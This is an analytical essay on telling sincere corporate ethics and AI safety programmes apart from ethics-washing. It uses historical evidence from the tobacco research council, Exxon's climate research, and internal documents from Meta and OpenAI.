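# How to tell sincere corporate ethics programmes from ethics-washing

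## What counts as ethics-washing and why sincerity is hard to judge

Ethics-washing means signalling a commitment to ethics without acting on it enough to match the signal. The term comes from the debate about technology companies, but the suspicion behind it is older. Tobacco, sugar, oil and chemical companies all paid for research into harms their products might cause, and AI developers now employ ethics and safety teams to find and reduce the harm AI systems may do. Some of these programmes change what a company does, while others mostly affect its reputation. The two kinds look much alike from outside because both have qualified staff, published papers and a page of principles.

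The term "ethics-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in a 1986 essay, according to Gatti, Conti and Seele (2025) in *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends*. Westerveld was writing about a card in a Fijian resort that asked guests to save the planet by reusing their towels, while the hotel was expanding with little regard for its surroundings. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) cited a talk Chris Marsden gave in May 2018 for the term "ethics-washing". Wagner himself complained that companies and governments liked ethics because it was easier than law.

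Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz who helped popularise the term, made the same complaint in 2019 after nine months on the European Commission's expert group on AI. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. Yet in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that the group's guidelines, which he called lukewarm and deliberately vague, were the best in the world on their subject.

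### Intention, behaviour, or both

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) of the Georgia Institute of Technology found only 20 English-language documents in a large academic database that used the term "ethics-washing" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Fifteen of those defined it, and all the definitions fit one schema, in which ethics-washing is signalling about ethics combined with an intention or behaviour that does not sufficiently match the signal.

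A company is ethics-washing only if it signals a commitment to ethics. One that does harm and never mentions ethics may be worse than one with a page of principles, but it is not ethics-washing. Somewhat awkwardly, this means the companies that promise most are the most exposed to the charge.

Writers disagree about what counts as ethics-washing. Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, defines it by intention, as when an organisation feigns ethical concern to improve how others see it. Other accounts define it by behaviour, such as exaggerating one's record or failing to do what one's stated principles require. Some combine the two. In an abstract posted by The Living Library, for example, a company promotes ethics research to defuse criticism and regulation and also makes no commitment to ethical behaviour. Scholars of greenwashing face the same choice. Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The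 Means and End of Greenwash*, define it as communication that misleads people into an overly positive view of a company's environmental record, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Becker-Olsen and Potucek (2013), in *Greenwashing*, include any organisation that spends more on promoting itself as green than on being green, which an auditor could in principle check.

Suppose one company's chief executive cares a great deal about harm but leaves the ethics team's reports unread. Another company funds an ethics team purely to please regulators, and the team gets dangerous products withdrawn. An account based on intention would count only the second company as ethics-washing, even though its team was the effective one. Biddle and colleagues choose the behavioural account for a practical reason. They consider it legitimate to talk about intentions, but assessors have to rely on what they can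 observe. Customers, journalists and legislators cannot see a company's motives, though they can sometimes see whether it delayed a launch.

Motives help to predict behaviour. A company that funds safety research because of press attention has a reason to stop when that attention fades. Outsiders therefore want to know a company's motive, but they have to infer it from conduct that would not have been worthwhile for a company with other motives.

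The behavioural account also sets no threshold for how large a gap is too large. Biddle and colleagues suggest weighing both the size of the gap and the harm that could follow from it, so overstating how strictly a company tests for bias is worse when the system could get someone wrongly arrested. The account does not require an agreed theory of ethics, because it compares a company's conduct with its own words. Companies can therefore make the charge harder to prove by using vague words. In their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, AI companies promised "generally" to empower trust and safety teams. It is hard to say what would break that promise, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to create its own scoring criteria before checking it.

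Safety-washing is ethics-washing about the safety of AI systems. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety washing*, gives the example of a company that starts a safety team and features it in the media but gives it little power. A commenter on that post objected that anyone can measure carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the term could be used to attack people who favour a different approach. Vaintrob accepted much of this but doubted that the right approach to climate or animal welfare is so clear either. The behavioural account partly answers the objection, because the assessor asks whether the company did what it said it would do, not whether it chose the best line of research. It does not help when a company has said only that it takes safety seriously.

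Researchers also use "safetywashing" for technical faults. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use it to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, and *Safety Washing* (2026) applies it to tests that overestimate how safe a model is. Both can happen at a company that has no safety team.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about corporate ethics programmes tend to mix up whether the researchers are sincere, whether the programme has any effect, and why the company pays for it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

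In March 2019, Google announced a council of outside advisers to help it apply its AI principles. The members were unpaid, were due to meet four times a year, and could give only advice that Google's developers were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days, following protests about its membership. The members may well have been serious people who meant to give careful advice, but the council had no effect on Google's products, and Biddle and colleagues doubt that it would have had much if it had lasted. It is unclear whether Google wanted publicity, advice, or some of each. By contrast, the hotel that used Westerveld's towel card wanted to save money, but the guests who obeyed the card probably did save some water.

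Neither the sincerity of a programme's staff nor the company's motive shows whether the programme has any effect, though defenders often argue from the first and critics from the second. Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team insisted that the company was behaving ethically, and blamed the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. She may have believed everything she said, but her sincerity would be very little evidence about DeepMind. Critics can also go too far and dismiss ethics as such, which Bietti (2020) calls "ethics bashing" in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*.

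The company's reason for paying is the hardest of these things to establish, partly because there is seldom only one. People within a company can support the same budget for different reasons. The chief executive may fear what the product could do, while the lawyers want a record of due care, the press office wants a story, and the recruiters know that good researchers like to work near a safety team. Even one person's motives can be mixed. Biddle and colleagues observe that leaders of technology firms may honestly want to develop AI responsibly and also have financial and reputational interests that push them to cut corners.

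AI adds a complication because safety work often improves the product. A model that reliably does what its user asks is safer in some respects and sells better. Ren and colleagues warn that companies can present capability gains as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise with general capability. They want developers to claim better safety only where it has improved more than capability gains would explain.

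For these reasons, there may be no answer to whether a company is sincere. It is more useful to ask which motive the company acts on when its motives conflict, for instance when its safety team wants another month of testing and a competitor has just released a model.

### How sincere people can run a programme with no effect

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for this in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977). They argued that an organisation needs more than efficiency to survive. Investors, governments and the public must also regard it as properly run, so it sets up the departments they expect a properly run organisation to have. Their examples include safety departments, to which organisations assign a value whether or not anyone can measure what they contribute.

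The rules that come with such a department get in the way of daily work. The organisation would lose standing if it dropped the department and efficiency if it enforced the rules, so it often keeps the department and lets the work go on much as before. Meyer and Rowan use the term "decoupling" for this gap between an organisation's formal policies or offices and what it does day to day.

Several habits maintain the gap. Managers delegate work to professionals without looking at it closely, and inspections become ceremonial. Goals become vague or shift from results to activity, so that hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and schools aim to produce students rather than learning. Nobody has to lie, because everyone assumes that others are doing their jobs. Meyer and Rowan say that the resulting good faith "is in no way fraudulent".

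Their paper is theoretical. Its examples come largely from schools and hospitals, and it ends with hypotheses for others to test. They also take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. People who commit themselves to the façade may work harder behind it to make things work.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to technology companies, drawing on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI. The interviewees found the engineers and product managers around them friendly and keen to help, but they lacked support from the leadership, and with it authority and resources. The sample is small and not random. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Still, the combination of willing colleagues and missing authority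 is what one would expect from Meyer and Rowan's argument.

Ali and colleagues also separate two forms of decoupling, and the difference matters when judging a company from outside. Suppose a developer has a rule that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. If staff skip the test when a deadline is close, there is a gap between policy and practice, which a leak or an audit could expose. If staff always run the test, but it is too weak to detect the danger or no result would ever delay a release, the gap is between means and ends. The company is still following its rule, so an auditor who checks only for compliance would pass it.

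### What the teams do and what they publish

Biddle and colleagues define an ethics office as a unit that works with an organisation's other units to bring operations into line with ethical values. Their examples include Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and the Trust and Safety Council that Twitter, now X, has since disbanded. Ethics teams draft principles, audit systems for bias, build tools that check a model for fairness or help explain its outputs, and review products before launch. Trust and safety teams deal with users who abuse a product. The safety teams at AI developers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and design safeguards against such uses. They also work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

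The leading developers mostly talk about safety rather than ethics. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website up to July 2025 and found "ethics" or a related word in 16 of them. In 2024 alone, OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" 687 times in these articles and "ethics" seven times. This can be read as a way to avoid awkward questions about fairness and power. For an assessor who holds companies to their own words, it mainly means that the promise to check is the one about safety.

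Most of these promises appear in two kinds of document. One is the frontier safety policy, in which a developer publishes rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later, but METR counted only twelve companies that had published one. Anthropic describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as "a voluntary framework", and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

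A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer writes and publishes with a model, describing its tests and known risks. The developer decides what to include. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). That is a lot of testing, but the number of hours doesn't show how effective it was.

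A model card can also give outsiders information they badly need. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with details of how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the field relies on a handful of opaque tools and had lacked such figures, and that people who use the classifier can now use it better.

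Publication is no longer entirely voluntary. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documentation from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers still partly set the criteria. They decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions.

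### The tests

Historians and sociologists of science, who have had decades of practice on other industries, do not try to read a company's mind. They look for conduct that would differ between a company that means it and one that does not:

- They compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote to one another, as historians did with the research council that American cigarette makers founded in the 1950s.
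- They look at which questions the company pays to have studied, because a sponsor can fund honest research into every cause of a disease except its own product.
- They read the contracts with outside researchers to learn who controls the data and who can stop a paper.
- They ask whether the ethics or safety office has ever made another part of the company change its plans, which is the test of power that Biddle and colleagues propose.
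- They find out what happened to employees who brought unwelcome findings to their managers.
- They check whether budgets, teams and promises survive once attention has moved on or money is short.
- They add up what the company has given up for its stated principles, and see whether its lobbyists ask for laws that fit them.

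## Comparing public statements with internal documents

The best evidence about the purpose of a corporate research programme is usually what managers wrote to one another when they set it up or argued over its future. They had to agree on what the money was for, and they did not expect outsiders to read their messages. Historians know most about tobacco companies, because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their files. By most estimates, more than 40 million pages were online by the time the US government took the companies to trial in 2004.

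### How historians make the comparison

Allan Brandt, a historian of medicine at Harvard, testified for the government in that case. He explained how historians work in the US Department of Justice's *United States’ Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*. Applied to a company, the method has four steps:

1. Collect private records from the period, such as letters, memos, minutes and drafts. The search has to be wide, because someone who looks only for damning remarks will find a few in any large company.
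2. Establish who wrote each document, when, for whom and with what standing. A chief lawyer advising his own company is better evidence of its policy than a chemist grumbling to a friend.
3. Set the document beside what the company was telling the public at the same date. Historians try to avoid "presentism", which means applying today's standards and knowledge to people in the past.
4. Look for corroboration from people in other jobs or other companies, and account for the documents that do not fit. Brandt tells his doctoral students that they are nearly ready to write when new material only repeats what they have already found.

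In *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*, Bartlett, Garry and McCambridge (2023) give a small example from ARISE, a network of scientists that tobacco companies set up in the late 1980s to counter public health policy. They searched the University of California's tobacco archive for the group's name, members and events, followed up the most promising leads, and checked their findings against public information. In a 1991 press release, ARISE insisted that it was "in no sense a lobby group", but the minutes of its 1990 meeting show that its members planned to advise on legislative reports and comment on proposed laws.

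### The tobacco research council

By late 1953 at least five epidemiological studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and *Time* and *Reader's Digest* had reported such findings. Cigarette sales and share prices fell. On 14 December Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, brought together the heads of all the other major companies except Liggett at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had stopped meeting in 1939, after a conviction for price fixing.

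The tobacco executives wanted to create a committee for "public information". John Hill, who had given up smoking in the 1940s, ran Hill and Knowlton, the public relations firm they were about to hire. He doubted that the committee would work, because he thought a campaign that merely called the harm of smoking unproven would look self-interested, and he advised them to sponsor research. They took his advice and founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

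In January 1954 the committee announced its formation in 448 newspapers with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", written by Hill and Knowlton. The companies accepted an interest in people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to cooperate closely with public health officials. The statement was an unusually clear signal of commitment to ethics, and it is unusually easy to check.

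The committee had a scientific advisory board of outside experts, which reviewed grant proposals. The committee's first chairman, Timothy Hartnett, had just retired as head of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The executive director, W.T. Hoyt, had no scientific background and started out as a Hill and Knowlton employee. A group of Hill and Knowlton executives and industry scientists chose the scientific director, the biologist C.C. Little, who described himself as "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". Hill and Knowlton's staff sat in on the scientific board's meetings for ten years.

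None of this proves much. A sincere industry might also have hired a publicist and a cautious biologist. The private papers are more informative, and Brandt's evidence includes several that sit close in time to a public statement on the same subject:

| Date | Public statement | Private document |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | The Frank Statement held that there was "no proof" that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. | Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, wrote that clinical studies "tend to confirm" the link with heavy, prolonged smoking. |
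| 1958 | The committee's bulletin for doctors declared that there were "too many unknowns" to give smoking a major role. | Three visiting scientists from the British tobacco industry reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. |
| 1968 | A pamphlet from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, claimed there was "still no proof" that smoking caused any disease. | The institute's own head of public relations, William Kloepfer, warned its president that they might be making "false or misleading statements". |
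| 1970 | A Tobacco Institute advertisement described an industry with "a great desire to learn the truth". | Helmut Wakeham of Philip Morris wrote that the industry was interested in evidence "which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. |

The first pair is the weakest. Teague was one scientist at one company, and he described a strong suspicion. Two prominent statisticians, Ronald Fisher and Joseph Berkson, were still disputing the studies years later, though both eventually became paid consultants to the industry. A careful person might have written in January 1954 that nobody had proved the case. By 1957 a study group convened by the main American cancer and heart organisations had called the evidence conclusive "beyond reasonable doubt", and in 1964 the Surgeon General's committee agreed after reviewing some 7,000 articles. The industry kept making the same claim,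 which became less honest as the evidence grew.

Wording matters as well as dates. Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reported in 1959 that his laboratory had identified about thirty compounds of one chemical family in cigarette smoke, eight of which caused skin cancer in mice. The next year the research committee told the press that chemical tests had found no substance in smoke "known to cause human cancer", or none concentrated enough to account for the skin cancers in animals. This statement could be literally true and still mislead readers.

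### Which documents settled the question of purpose

The papers in the table mostly establish what people in the industry knew. They don't show what the research committee was for, since a company that privately feared its product was dangerous might well pay for honest research to fix it. To establish the committee's purpose, historians need documents in which senior people discuss the programme itself.

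Some internal documents date from the start of a programme. On 15 December 1953, the day after the Plaza Hotel meeting, Hartnett wrote that cancer research could be "only half an answer" and that the other half was public relations, which he called basically a selling tool. He thought one of the hardest problems would be how to handle "significantly negative research results". He became the committee's chairman a few months later. Hoyt, the executive director, wrote in 1955 that the committee's main purposes were research and public relations, and that his job was to balance the two.

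These papers alone are compatible with mixed motives, but two later ones are much harder to explain away. In July 1963, while preparing for the Surgeon General's report, Brown & Williamson's chief counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that the committee "was conceived as a public relations gesture" and had functioned as a public relations operation, "however undefiled" its scientific board and grants might be. In 1974 Alexander Spears, the research director of another company, Lorillard, wrote that the industry had chosen its joint health research programmes for purposes such as public relations, political relations and "position for litigation" rather than scientific goals.

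These documents are good evidence by every part of the method. Both men were senior, wrote privately and were not trying to discredit the industry. One was a lawyer and the other a scientist, and they worked for competing companies and wrote eleven years apart. Yeaman thought the companies should pay for a lavishly funded, autonomous and "uncontrolled" new organisation to find out what in cigarette smoke caused cancer and whether they could remove it. He accepted that this might hurt them in court. The companies' motives conflicted, and they did not take up his proposal.

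In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, described a "holding strategy" of nearly twenty years that included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging objective research. A 1979 memo by Thomas Osdene of Philip Morris listed any attempt to relate human disease to smoking among the subjects to avoid.

### The evidence that does not fit

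Several facts count against the view that the committee was entirely a sham. Its grantees published in reputable, peer-reviewed journals. Its scientific board expressed "strong opposition" when executives wanted it to take part in more aggressive publicity, and in 1958 the industry founded the Tobacco Institute partly to keep such publicity work away from the scientists. The institute's counsel said this would keep Little "inviolate and untainted in his ivory tower". Industry lawyers favoured the separation because they saw Little as a possible witness.

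The council also paid for some research that its sponsors did not want. Brown & Williamson papers that reached Congress and the press in the 1990s include a March 1977 memo by Ernest Pepples, the company's general counsel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding*. Pepples was "somewhat jarred" to learn that the council was testing whether tobacco smoke condensate caused tumours in mice. He called the experiments "red light" tests that would be a serious burden if they came out in court. His surprise suggests that the lawyers did not completely control the council.

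But Pepples also saw that this independence was useful. He wrote in 1978 that a responsible manufacturer needed to know the state of the science but could not risk in-house work that would "turn sour", because it could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit". Research by an independent council was safer. The board's independence was therefore partly real, which is why it was useful to the companies.

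The lawyers funded work they wanted to control through "special project" grants, which they awarded to scores of scientists and research organisations during the 1970s and 1980s without going through the scientific board. Pepples wrote that the special projects were designed to find scientists and doctors who might serve as industry witnesses in lawsuits or before legislators. Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University was refused an ordinary grant in 1981, and the lawyers then paid for his work on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer. The US Department of Justice (2003), in findings it proposed to the court before the trial, listed six cigarette companies and one parent company as having approved the lawyers' recommendations.

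The researchers believed they were independent. Rothschild told the Los Angeles Times that he knew of no restrictions on what he could find and that there was "no quid pro quo". Carl Seltzer, formerly of Harvard, received such grants for years and argued that smoking did not cause heart disease. He pointed out that the council had also supported research against the companies' interests. Both men may have been right about their own work, since the lawyers had picked them for what they already thought or were already studying.

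### What the court decided

By the time of its 1993 annual report the council had given out more than $223 million in research grants. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that the industry's 1998 settlement with American states dissolved the council, the Tobacco Institute and a third body that studied indoor air. The federal government brought its own case against the companies in 1999.

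In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that the pledges in the Frank Statement "were not false when made", that the council had fulfilled them over several decades, and that the government had not proved any specific intent to defraud consumers. This was a serious defence, because a court has to be sure of intention in a way that a historian or a customer does not.

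In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found in a 1,742-page opinion that there was "overwhelming evidence" that the industry had violated federal racketeering law, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She ordered the companies to publish corrective statements and to stop using words like "light" and "low tar". She particularly criticised the lawyers, who she said had "played an absolutely central role" in the scheme (CNN Money, 2006). She excluded Liggett, which had stayed away in 1953, from the ruling. The judgment also barred the companies from re-creating the council in form or function, and critics cited this when Philip Morris International began funding a new body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, in 2017.

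### Exxon's climate research

Unlike the tobacco council, which mostly avoided the question that mattered, Exxon's scientists directly studied the greenhouse effect from the late 1970s. In 1979 they began fitting out a supertanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. They also built climate models with university researchers and published in scientific journals. Nobody has shown that this work was a public relations exercise, and the results were good.

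The company told the general public something different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. In 2000, after merging with Mobil to become ExxonMobil, the company ran an advertisement titled "Unsettled Science" in *The New York Times*.

A critic comparing a company's public statements with its internal documents could pick a few unrepresentative examples out of hundreds. To avoid this problem, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, 2017) classified 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", which were paid advertisements in *The New York Times* that looked like opinion pieces. Among the documents that took a position, 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed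 papers and 80 per cent of the internal documents accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, and 81 per cent expressed doubt.

In a published comment, Exxon's research chief Vijay Swarup mainly objected that the study had wrongly combined two companies. Many of the advertorials came from Mobil before the 1999 merger, while most of the early research came from Exxon. The complaint is fair, because the test depends on the same organisation knowing one thing and telling the public another. Supran and Oreskes responded in 2020 with further documents. They found that Mobil had also engaged in mainstream climate research while it ran the advertisements, that Exxon had also expressed doubt in public before the merger, and that the merged company continued to do so.

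Exxon published its climate research in journals, as it has pointed out, so it can hardly have hidden it. This makes its case unlike that of the tobacco companies. But Exxon told newspaper readers something different from what its researchers had reported to climate scientists.

In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf took all the global warming projections they could find in documents by Exxon scientists from 1977 to 2003 and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the measure. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in academic and government projections of the time. Exxon responded that those who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It has also cited a New York judge who cleared it in 2019 of misleading investors. But that case was about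 how the company accounted for future climate rules, and the judge wrote that he was not absolving it of responsibility for climate change.

The Exxon case is probably the more useful comparison for AI. The leading developers employ good researchers who publish uncomfortable findings about their own models. Exxon's researchers also published uncomfortable findings for years, but the company still told the public something different.

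### Meta's research on its users

Outsiders have seen more of Meta's internal research than that of almost any other AI developer, though most of it is about Facebook and Instagram, not AI models. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages to *The Wall Street Journal* and to Congress. According to one internal slide from 2019, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, a fact the slide's headline had indeed left out. Meta also said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled were more likely to think Instagram helped than harmed.

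"Project Mercury" is closer to the tobacco pattern. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Meta's products. Those who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a court filing by American school districts that Reuters reported in November 2025. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The filing alleges that the company attributed the finding to the "existing media narrative", while staff privately assured its head of public policy that the research was valid. One employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble what tobacco companies had done. Meta later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

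Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that it had listened to parents and made real changes for over a decade. The objection is reasonable, because the participants knew they had given up Facebook, and people who expect to feel better often report that they do. But the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2020 that had the same weakness and found a small improvement in well-being. If Meta doubted its own result, it could have repeated the study with a better design.

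By the historian's standards, the case is suggestive but incomplete. The extracts, which the plaintiffs' lawyers chose, establish that Meta had the finding and that some staff believed it, which makes them similar to Teague's survey. Settling the matter would require a document in which somebody with authority explains why the project should end.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million in total. Neither jury had to decide why Meta ended Project Mercury. Meta disagreed with both verdicts and said it would contest them.

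In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's leaked internal rules for its AI chatbots, which allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, the company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The company had been telling parents that it took teenagers' safety seriously, but few parents would have accepted the rule its chief ethicist had reportedly approved.

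### The OpenAI records

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its mission as a non-profit. The case revealed emails, private notes and sworn testimony from the company's first years. They relate to two promises, to be open and to serve humanity before profit.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it publicly promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Elon Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that openness was useful in the meantime for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI's private plan therefore differed from its public promise almost from the beginning.

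His stated reason, however, was the fear that if OpenAI published everything, somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could build an unsafe system. The email is evidence that OpenAI was less sincere about openness than about risk. An email to Musk from Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, in September 2017 also supports OpenAI's sincerity about risk. They said Musk's demand for control worried them, because OpenAI existed partly to prevent anyone from using AI to become a dictator. They were writing privately to their main donor and had a good deal to lose.

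In personal notes from late 2017, Brockman considered whether to assure Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, and wrote that if it turned into a company three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI has accused Musk of quoting the notes selectively, and points out that he had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control. Musk owns a competing AI developer, xAI, so he has an interest in how people read these papers. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether any promises had been broken.

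The records contain more about ownership than about how OpenAI ran its safety work. The closest evidence on safety is an account that the journalist Keach Hagey published in 2025. According to Hagey, the chief executive, Sam Altman, told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression. This may have been an attempt to skip a safety rule, but the account describes a conversation, and a misunderstanding would look much the same. Sutskever, who used material from Murati in a memo to the board against Altman, acknowledged under questioning in 2025 that he had relied on her heavily and had not checked some of the material with the people involved.

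### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difficulty is that internal documents can take years to become public. Hill gave his papers to the Wisconsin Historical Society in 1964, but his client files stayed closed until 1989, and researchers could not use them until 1992, almost forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting. When Brandt visited the Tobacco Institute in 1986 and asked for historical material, an employee told him that outsiders could not see it. Exxon's early climate papers took more than thirty years to reach the public. Internal documents from Meta and OpenAI took between two and nine years, but an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

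The surviving records are also a biased sample. According to a US Department of Justice summary of the tobacco case, in July 2004 the court partly granted a request to sanction Philip Morris for destroying evidence, and it found fault with eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level". What remains reaches the public through leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers, who choose the worst of it. Only some companies have been sued or have had a leaker like Facebook's Frances Haugen. Much less internal correspondence about safety has come out of Anthropic or Google DeepMind than out of OpenAI, but this doesn't count for or against them.

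In hindsight, now that everyone knows cigarettes kill, a tentative remark from 1953 looks like a confession and sincere doubt looks like a lie. This mistake is more likely with AI than it was with tobacco, because researchers still disagree about how dangerous AI systems are. An employee who wrote in 2023 that a model might be catastrophic was giving an opinion that colleagues could reasonably reject. Until AI has an equivalent of the Surgeon General's report on smoking, comparing public statements with internal documents works better for narrower factual questions, such as whether a company ran a test it claimed to have run.

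Historians interpret the record differently, and many have been paid to interpret it. *The 'common knowledge' of Quebecers* (Callard, 2015) cites a count of 50 historians who had served as expert witnesses in more than 314 American tobacco trials. Those hired by the companies often testified that smokers had long known the risks. *Everyone knew but no one had proof*, by the Stanford historian Robert Proctor, describes a second argument, that doctors had honest doubts well after the 1950s. As its title suggests, the two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if everybody knew that smoking was harmful, it is unclear what experts could still honestly doubt.

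Proctor testifies for smokers and discloses this. Brandt, who charged the government $350 an hour, had always refused to appear in court until he read the statements of three historians on the other side, which he considered "grossly inadequate". Lawyers for two tobacco companies subpoenaed Proctor's unfinished book manuscript, emails and hard drive, according to The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians*.

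Both sides paid their historians, but anyone can check which records each historian used, so the two sides' testimony need not be given equal weight. Brandt complained that the defence's experts had ignored what the industry knew and how it had influenced public opinion. The same thing happened in Quebec, where two historians testified for the companies in 2013 that a "deluge" of anti-smoking news had informed the public. They had not looked at internal documents, and they declined to consider advertising. The court made them hand over newspaper clippings collected by students, who had also copied the advertisements. Callard, who works for an anti-smoking group, sorted 9,765 items from 1950 to 1989. About 37 per cent were "anti-smoking" stories by the historians' own definition, and 36 per cent were cigarette advertisements. She sorted them alone and admits that this was subjective, but the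 advertisements are not hard to recognise. The judge refused to "give any credence" to the two historians' opinion on when smokers should have known the risks, and relied on Proctor's instead.

The last problem is that companies learn to keep damaging admissions out of their records. A 1989 planning document shows that a British tobacco company knew its voluntary codes were ineffective, but no competent lawyer today would want a client to write that down. Pepples understood the risk by 1978, when he preferred that dangerous research be done outside his company. AI developers have seen what happened to Meta and OpenAI, and their staff can discuss sensitive matters by phone or in self-deleting messages.

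## Which questions the company pays to have studied

Companies can learn to keep admissions out of their emails, but it is harder for them to hide what they pay researchers to study. Grants, calls for proposals and scientific papers are mostly public, and they appear long before a lawsuit exposes the company's private files. An outsider can test a research programme by listing the questions the company could have funded and checking which ones it avoided.

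It is hard to make a fair list of the questions a company could have funded, because a critic can always think of a study it didn't fund. A fair list uses questions people were asking at the time, such as those that independent scientists had raised, that regulators needed answered, or that concerned risks the company had itself named. Every programme will leave some of these out, since money is limited. The gaps are suspicious when they fall mostly where an unwelcome answer would have cost the company sales. Even then there may be an ordinary explanation, such as that the study was impractical or somebody else was already doing it.

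### Safe research

Safe research is research a company funds because its likely results will not threaten sales. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, found it in all eight industries they examined: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco. They reviewed 68 pieces of literature on how companies influence science, and sorted the methods into five broad strategies, which they divided into 19 narrower ones and 64 specific tactics. In the broad strategies, companies:

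- influence which research gets done and published;
- undermine unwelcome findings and the people who make them;
- spread favourable findings through friendly organisations, events and the press;
- press governments to adopt rules of evidence that suit industry;
- build trust in their own science, or hide their part in it.

A company can fund good science while avoiding questions whose answers might hurt its sales. When independent studies linked smoking to cancer, tobacco companies paid for research into hormones and "nervous tension" as other possible causes. Alcohol companies have funded research on alcohol education. A careful trial of an education programme can establish whether it changed how much people drink, but not whether a higher tax would have worked better.

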